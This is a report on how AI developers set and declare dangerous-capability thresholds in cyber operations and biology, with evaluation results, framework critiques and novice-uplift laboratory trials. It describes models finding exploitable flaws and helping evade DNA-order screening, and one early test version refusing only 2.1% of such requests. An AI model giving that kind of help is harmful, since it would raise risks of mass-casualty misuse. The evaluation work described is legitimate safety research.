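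Both companies have also begun to rely more on written arguments. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed CB-1 or CB-2. Its policy instead calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of an individual or small team causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It also reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is probably right. But a model may then count as dangerous only from the date an internal committee stops finding such an argument persuasive.

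### One model, several dates

The dates can be weeks apart, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

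| Rule | Date on which Astra counts as dangerous in cyber operations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Probably its first evaluation, before 6 August 2026 |
| OpenAI Critical, if "cannot rule out" is enough | 6 August |
| OpenAI Critical, if the company has to be convinced | By 1 September |
| Google DeepMind's cyber level, counting actual access | 3 September at the earliest |
| Anthropic's policy as it stood in May | Never |

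The date for High is inferred from OpenAI having already placed a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at that level. The date for Google DeepMind's level is also inferred, because the company has published no assessment of Astra. That date would be earlier if Google DeepMind assumed public release without safeguards, and Astra might not reach the level at all if the company judged that OpenAI's access restrictions worked well.

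The main change between 6 August and 1 September was in the evidence. OpenAI ran more tests, and its experts watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Astra also got full marks on a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the problems in training, so the company built a newer set to check. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the two kinds of system OpenAI described may not count as many. The company relied on the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows. Someone applying the threshold more strictly could have waited for more examples and chosen a later date.

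A few weeks either way hardly matter to someone comparing the danger with an AGI forecast for 2050, but the choice of level makes a bigger difference. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it raised the possibility of Critical. GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, failed all ten of its attempts on the simulated network. A forecaster worried about more frequent attacks of a familiar kind should probably use the February date, while one worried about unprecedented attacks should use August or September.

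### What would make a threshold auditable

An auditor must be able to repeat a company's test and reach the same verdict, but the published frameworks rarely make this possible. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall.

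Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which strengthens the case for keeping an AGI date as a guard against them. The grades cover written commitments rather than what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

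OpenAI sets in advance the automated test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. But the final decision reflects "holistic judgment" by an internal advisory group, and the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. An outsider with the same scores could reach a different conclusion, and neither side could show that the other was wrong.

For cyber operations, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all companies. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated network attack often enough that the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. Using the lower end is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. The number of attempts, the computing budget and the software that runs the model would be fixed beforehand.

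That last safeguard does not work, because the lower end of the chosen interval (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A single lucky attempt would still be enough. A higher bar would fix the problem but might change which models cross. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, Mythos Preview would still pass, since six successes in ten attempts give a lower end of about 26%, but GPT-5.5 would not, since two in ten give about 3%.

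InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from internal code. Because perplexity measures general ability, a limit based on it alone would not show whether a model had become dangerous in a particular field.

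Outcome-based thresholds require even more disclosure. An auditor would have to know how often the company's identity checks fail, how easily users get around its monitoring and refusals, and how well it protects the model from theft. Someone would also need the power to demand these records. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide standard. A company therefore takes less legal risk by writing a vague threshold than by writing a precise one and failing to comply with it.

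Biology is further than cyber operations from having an auditable threshold. Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages and found that existing tests mostly cover the stages where the obstacle is a lack of information. There is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the stages that depend on physical work and practical skill, which include some of the most consequential. The researchers declined to propose a number for the threshold.

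## The 2025 declarations on biology and what followed

Without an agreed test for biology, each developer had to judge for itself when a model might help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all faced that decision within six months in 2025:

| Date in 2025 | Model | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | OpenAI's deep research | Medium risk, but "on the cusp" of High |
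| May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards applied, without knowing whether the model needed them |
| 18 June | OpenAI's upcoming models | Expected to reach High |
| 17 July | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
| 1 August | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning reached, critical capability level undecided |
| 7 August | OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High |

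In none of these cases did the developer conclude that a model had definitely crossed its threshold.

### OpenAI's warning in February

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and reports what it finds. OpenAI rated it Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) added that several biology tests showed the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, and that OpenAI expected them to cross that line soon. The company urged others to prepare for much lower informational barriers, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

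Deep research beat the average human score on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. But when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol, it got 28% right, compared with 42% for the median scientist with a PhD.

Until April 2025, OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model that was still rated above Medium after safeguards were applied. A High rating was therefore probably less of a problem for OpenAI in July than it would have been in February, which may partly explain the delay between the warning and the declaration.

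### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used rule-out tests, which can show that a model is safely below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. Claude Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out that it had crossed the novice threshold, so the company applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

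The most important result came from a planning exercise. People who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because the result was close. This was reasonable, since a trial with eight to ten people in each group cannot reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. Opus 4 also scored just above the rule-in mark on one of two long virology tasks, and between the rule-out and rule-in marks on the other. Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7 and kept the ordinary safeguards.

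Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and how far uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world. It ran no chemical tests of its own, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish. ASL-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published case for applying it was almost entirely about biological weapons.

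Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed the model did not need them. The company had begun preparing them before the model was ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but that the company expected a model released soon afterwards might.

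### OpenAI's declaration in July

In its next statement, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI expected models it had not yet released to reach High, but said its current models, including o3, remained below that level. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse.

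A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the ability to operate websites and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High anyway. OpenAI argued that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that although each new model looked only slightly better than the last, several small improvements could together cross it. Anthropic's Opus 4 system card describes a similar worry about a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the moment when a model crosses an important threshold.

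No single test result forced OpenAI's decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models for developers, judged it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience the most, and that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months. Help for experienced people only loosely supports treating the model as High, because that threshold concerns novices, but the experts also warned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

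OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, only Anthropic had run a trial that measured how much its model helped people. OpenAI relied on question sets and expert opinion. In August, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5* used the same precautionary wording for the reasoning version of the company's next model.

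### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, which explores several hypotheses at once, had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios and at some stages to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind said it needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and it added safeguards in the meantime.

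The model did better than its predecessors on every external benchmark Google DeepMind used for these hazards. Experts found that its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but still had gaps. The company did not disclose which scenarios set off the warning, because it feared the details would help attackers. The finding covers four kinds of weapon together, so calling it a biological declaration is partly an inference, although most of the benchmarks tested biology.

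The critical level at the time required a model to significantly assist a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company updated its framework the next month. The new wording concerns expected harm, so a later verdict under it would not settle whether Deep Think had reached the old level.

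### What a precautionary declaration dates

A precautionary declaration is a decision under uncertainty, and a simple calculation shows why a company might make it early. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards, L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, and p the company's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth adding when:

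p > C / L

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the company should apply them once the probability p that its model is dangerous exceeds 2%. A forecaster who wants to know when the model is more likely than not to be dangerous has to wait until p reaches 50%, which would take another two years if p rose by two percentage points a month. The declaration marks when the company lost confidence that its model was safe, and the capability itself may arrive much later.

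Under the formula, the date can also move without any change in the model. Once a company has built its safeguards, applying them to another model takes less work, so C falls and a lower probability is enough to justify a declaration. Anthropic had prepared its safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4, which lowered C, but not to zero, since it expected the safeguards to block some legitimate questions.

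OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from precaution to a finding on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, but nobody can confirm so quickly that a model has crossed a biological threshold. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot ask a novice to make a real biological weapon, and even a harmless substitute needs a laboratory, volunteers and months of work.

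The biological record therefore has a clear date for the first precaution but not for when models crossed the capability threshold. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1, which had replaced the threshold it could not rule out for Opus 4. On Anthropic's judgement, the crossing probably came between May 2025 and that assessment. A forecaster should enter it as a range and not count the table's entries as six independent confirmations, since OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were three weeks apart and had the same justification.

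### The higher thresholds in 2026

Developers have since focused more on whether models could help experts or contribute to novel weapons. One of Anthropic's later system cards lists a virology uplift trial and two rounds of expert red-teaming for ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part in one of those rounds.

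Anthropic then changed how it reports its conclusions, starting with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under its rewritten policy. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, describes a shift in emphasis from ruling thresholds in or out to assessing overall risk, with regular reports covering all the company's models together. An overall assessment may give a better picture of the danger, but it is less likely to produce a date.

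Anthropic said in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The uplift Anthropic described comes close to meeting the 2025 version of the upper threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. A forecaster who applied that version could reasonably date expert uplift to June 2026 or earlier, while one who applied the narrower wording of May 2026 would conclude that it had not yet happened.

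As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly declared a model Critical, or the equivalent, in biology. When OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced the Critical level for cybersecurity only. Google DeepMind's single CBRN level is closer to High, so the company has no equivalent of Critical to declare.

The most detailed independent evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions before the release, including one without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. The model answered about 61% of difficult virology questions correctly, three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times the expert baseline. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on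 tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. It was also slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

These results are good evidence against a sudden jump between September and November, but much weaker evidence about how close either model is to Critical. Anthropic had already stopped relying on the virology test's expert baseline in May 2025, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten it.

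OpenAI's own tests more closely match the definition of Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two leading experts in pandemic science who tried to get dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is some evidence that the model is below Critical, but the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. An expert who worked with the model on their own promising idea might get more out of it.

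The other way to reach Critical is for a model to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI had an outside company, Sequitur Research, test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete alone with harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would indicate concerning uplift on this test, so even an excellent result would not by itself establish when a model crossed the threshold.

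SecureBio's most consequential finding was about safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate classifiers to check conversations and block them. With the classifiers off, earlier test versions had refused every request in the DNA-screening test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full public safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have faced a safeguard either way. But with the early version, they would have had only the classifiers to defeat, and OpenAI can switch those off for trusted users. The date on which people can use a dangerous capability may therefore depend on a training fault that has little to do with how much biology the model knows.

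### Self-grading and the benefits of alarm

Critics' two main objections to these declarations are that companies assess their own models and that the tests are open to doubt. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, pointed out that the safety frameworks were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Even under California's later law, developers choose the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined whether the tests show that a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon, the judgement Anthropic needed them to support.

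Developers can reply that outsiders now do much of the testing. Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning exercise, and SecureBio chose its own methods for GPT-6.2 Astra, published results that were partly unflattering to OpenAI and got a fault fixed before release. Outside testing does check the evidence, but it is a weaker check on how developers classify their models. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after receiving access, and OpenAI alone decides which level a model has reached.

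The other objection is that companies benefit from public alarm, because a model that might help build weapons sounds powerful and makes its developer look indispensable to governments. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, thought it notable that OpenAI published its June warning one day after it accepted a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that the company also wanted to do more work with the government and its national laboratories.

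The timing is weak evidence of a motive, since OpenAI had already given essentially the same warning in February. Outside specialists also took the decision about ChatGPT agent seriously. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security organization, called it a "significant step".

Anthropic answered sceptics in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It described a catastrophe of this kind as unlikely but very severe, said that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk, and disclosed that a small laboratory trial in 2024 had found no evidence that Claude helped. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that result if it had only wanted to raise alarm.

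The two objections also imply opposite errors, since a company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards would declare too late and one that profits from alarm would declare too early. Anthropic's decisions suggest that the bias can differ by threshold. It applied safeguards to Opus 4 although the main trial result was within its acceptable range, but it narrowed CB-2 when its models met the literal wording. The novice date is therefore more likely to be too early than the expert date is.

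## Whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology

Whether developers declared too early depends on how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Researchers have tested this by asking models written questions, giving novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and having novices work with real cells and DNA in a laboratory. Written questions are best at showing that a model has not crossed a threshold, since a model that can't answer them probably can't guide anyone either. Problems at a computer show whether novices can get the knowledge out of the model. Only a laboratory trial shows whether they can use that knowledge and so comes close to observing a model cross a threshold. With the models of mid-2025, researchers measured a large benefit at the computer and a small one, if any, in the laboratory.

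### What the models know about virology

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged only 22% on portions of it in their own specialities, even though they could consult anything except colleagues and AI.

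The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements and asks for all the correct ones. Someone who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get 21% of the questions right, if the mistakes were independent. At 93% per statement, the score would be 60%. The gap between experts and models is therefore probably much wider on the whole test than on any single statement.

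| Who took the test | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% |
| Experts, in their own specialities | 22% |
| Novices with 2025 models | 28% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone, November 2026 | About 61% |

The models overtook the experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. METR (2026) notes that most biology benchmarks stopped helping developers rule out danger at about that time, which fits the timing of the precautionary declarations. The result doesn't show that o3 could guide a novice, because the questions describe each failed experiment in an expert's technical language, whereas a novice would first have to notice and describe what mattered.

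### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, with or without AI. Those with AI could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

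AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly nine in ten gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

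The eighth set was a long virology task, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this left AI with little to add. If they are right, AI helps much less once a person has the right source. But finding sources can't be AI's only benefit, because people with AI also corrected major errors in their answers more often.

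Novices often did worse than the models they consulted. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. A similar gap appeared in a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), where models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. A benchmark score can therefore greatly overstate what an ordinary user gets from a model.

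Only ten people answered the biology study's written questions, and some participants, though novices in biology, had experience testing language models. Still, the effect was large, and a forecaster whose threshold required only expert-level answers from an untrained person could reasonably say it was crossed in 2025. The developers' thresholds require help with making a weapon, and answers alone are not enough for that.

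### The Active Site trial

Researchers had done very little to measure how much AI helps with physical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and calls this help "real uplift", meaning an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory, as opposed to what they know. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran a far larger trial, reported in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

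The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

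The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

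Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore reports a positive trend alongside the null result.

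Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

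### What the null result excludes

With nine successes among 153 people, the trial could not have measured a moderate effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the much lower rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

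The result is still evidence about how much AI helped. By a rough calculation, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as they are if it doubled the success rate, and nearly 40 times as probable as they are if it increased the rate fivefold. The calculation gives each hypothesis the internet-only rate that best fits the data. The trial should thus move a forecaster only slightly away from believing that mid-2025 AI doubled a novice's chances, and a long way from believing that it multiplied them by five.

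After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The same model gave a direct estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence of three tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be wrong to compound the 1.4 over those tasks and conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing.

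Under the formula for annual risk, an annual probability of catastrophe of 0.1% would rise to 0.14% if AI multiplied the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.4 and changed nothing else. With the multiplier at the top of the interval, it would rise to about 0.26%, well short of the 1% in the earlier illustration. AI would also have to increase the number of attempts or the damage from each success to raise it to 1%.

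AI gave novices only a small uplift, but Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some succeeded at all. Most of those who did had no AI. The trial was easier than a real attempt in important ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and some tasks, particularly the DNA assembly, were simplified. Nobody tried to make a dangerous agent, produce it in quantity or spread it.

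### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this knowledge comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory, which a language model can't acquire by reading. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, better models might help novices little, and the novice threshold could go uncrossed for years even as benchmark scores kept rising.

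A later analysis of the trial's transcripts weakens that interpretation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, compared the models' advice with participants' laboratory notebooks. They focused on the planning stage of the DNA task, which involves choosing components and a method and requires no manual skill. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right components, but only 12 of the group made the right product, so most appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench.

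The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. If 12 of 29 did, the success rate at the bench was about 41%, roughly twice the 21% that the original figures implied. The errors often came from the models' bad advice. DNA assembly was also the one task that fewer people completed with AI than without it.

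The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who used the wrong components might have failed anyway. But if the models had given all 60 people who requested materials the right plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. Better advice alone might have doubled the success rate on that task, although many people would still have failed to produce the virus.

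Novices' success at growing cells is another reason to doubt that they always need a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. The popularity of YouTube suggests that watching someone else do the work can replace some personal instruction. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard.

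Automation could remove some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to perform a routine DNA assembly, and all three physical runs produced the right result after the model corrected errors that the software flagged. The test covered one standard procedure on equipment that someone else had set up, so it shows only that some steps need less manual skill than others.

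Novices' inability to judge a model's advice may be the more lasting obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior researchers, said the models often gave quick, plausible and wrong answers. An expert would have caught many of these mistakes. If this is right, how much a model helps novices depends heavily on how often it is wrong, and it could help them much more once errors become rare, even if they learn nothing.

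Recent models seem to make fewer of the errors that spoiled the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Models still make many errors on harder tests. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), where models have to decide which DNA constructs would serve a scientific aim and plan how to build them, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6%. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge but often failed to apply it unprompted, and a novice would not know which hint to give. However, the marking rewards agreement with what the laboratory decided,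 so a different but sensible choice could lose points.

A 2026 model might therefore do well on the trial's simplified DNA task and still mislead a novice who had to design a project from the beginning. Benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may similarly leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another 100 tasks on raw experimental data.

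### Early declarations or late trials

The trial is relevant to the 2025 declarations because it included two of the models they covered, Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from its release in August. When 77 people used these and other models for weeks without classifiers, the benefit was too small for the trial to detect. Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. On this reading, the developers took a reasonable precaution but acted early, and anyone who dated novice uplift to mid-2025 should choose a later date.

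The other reading is that the trial measured outdated models. According to METR's post, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Users were also inexperienced with AI, and their skill may improve even when the models don't. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

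These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about the models of mid-2025 and the second is about their successors. The first is probably right about Opus 4 and GPT-5, if a threshold requires AI to multiply a novice's chances several times. None of the developers has said how much uplift in a laboratory counts as meaningful or significant, so someone who thought a factor of 1.4 was enough could still defend the 2025 date. The second reading is plausible for the models of late 2026, but the evidence for it so far comes from transcripts and benchmarks. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but as of early December no results from it, or from any other large laboratory trial with 2026 models, appear to be available. The earlier trial therefore makes a crossing in the first few months after May 2025 less likely, but it doesn't narrow the 2025–2026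 range.

Repeating the trial with current models would do the most to settle the matter. METR's post gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect, which would raise the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 22%. By a standard approximation, a trial with roughly 90 people in each group, only slightly larger than the first trial, would have a 90% chance of detecting that increase. Detecting a doubling, to about 13%, would take around 350 people in each group. A gain of 15 points would suggest that the developers made their declarations perhaps a year early. If a trial of the larger size again detected no effect, the declarations would look much more premature, and the case for tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier would be stronger.

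The repeat should ideally include a third group using the mid-2025 models. Without one, a better result in the AI group might only mean that people had become more skilled at using AI in general. METR's post estimates that the first trial cost $1.9 million and says most of the cost is fixed, so adding another set of models would be fairly simple if developers still offered the old ones.

Even a clear success would date only one part of the threshold. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that researchers rely on snapshots because the risk along the whole path to an attack is so hard to test. The link from laboratory skill to harm is also uncertain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial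 with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year. That could date a crossing in laboratory skill to within roughly six months, but forecasters would learn the date only after researchers had finished the trial and analysed the results.

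## Why biological design tools follow a separate timeline

The participants in Active Site's trial who had AI used chatbots, so the results cannot show when biological design tools might become dangerous. A scientist specifies what a protein or genome should do, and a design tool proposes sequences that might do it. Someone then has to make and test those sequences, and the tool does not coach them through the experiments. Such a tool would have been little use to the trial's participants, but it might help an experienced virologist make something that nobody could make before.

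### How design tools differ from chatbots

Two prominent design tools, the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2, work much like chatbots but predict genetic sequences instead of words. Their training data included the genomes of viruses, bacteria, plants and animals, according to *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026). Other tools estimate the effect of a mutation or generate new proteins. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which changes would help the virus escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

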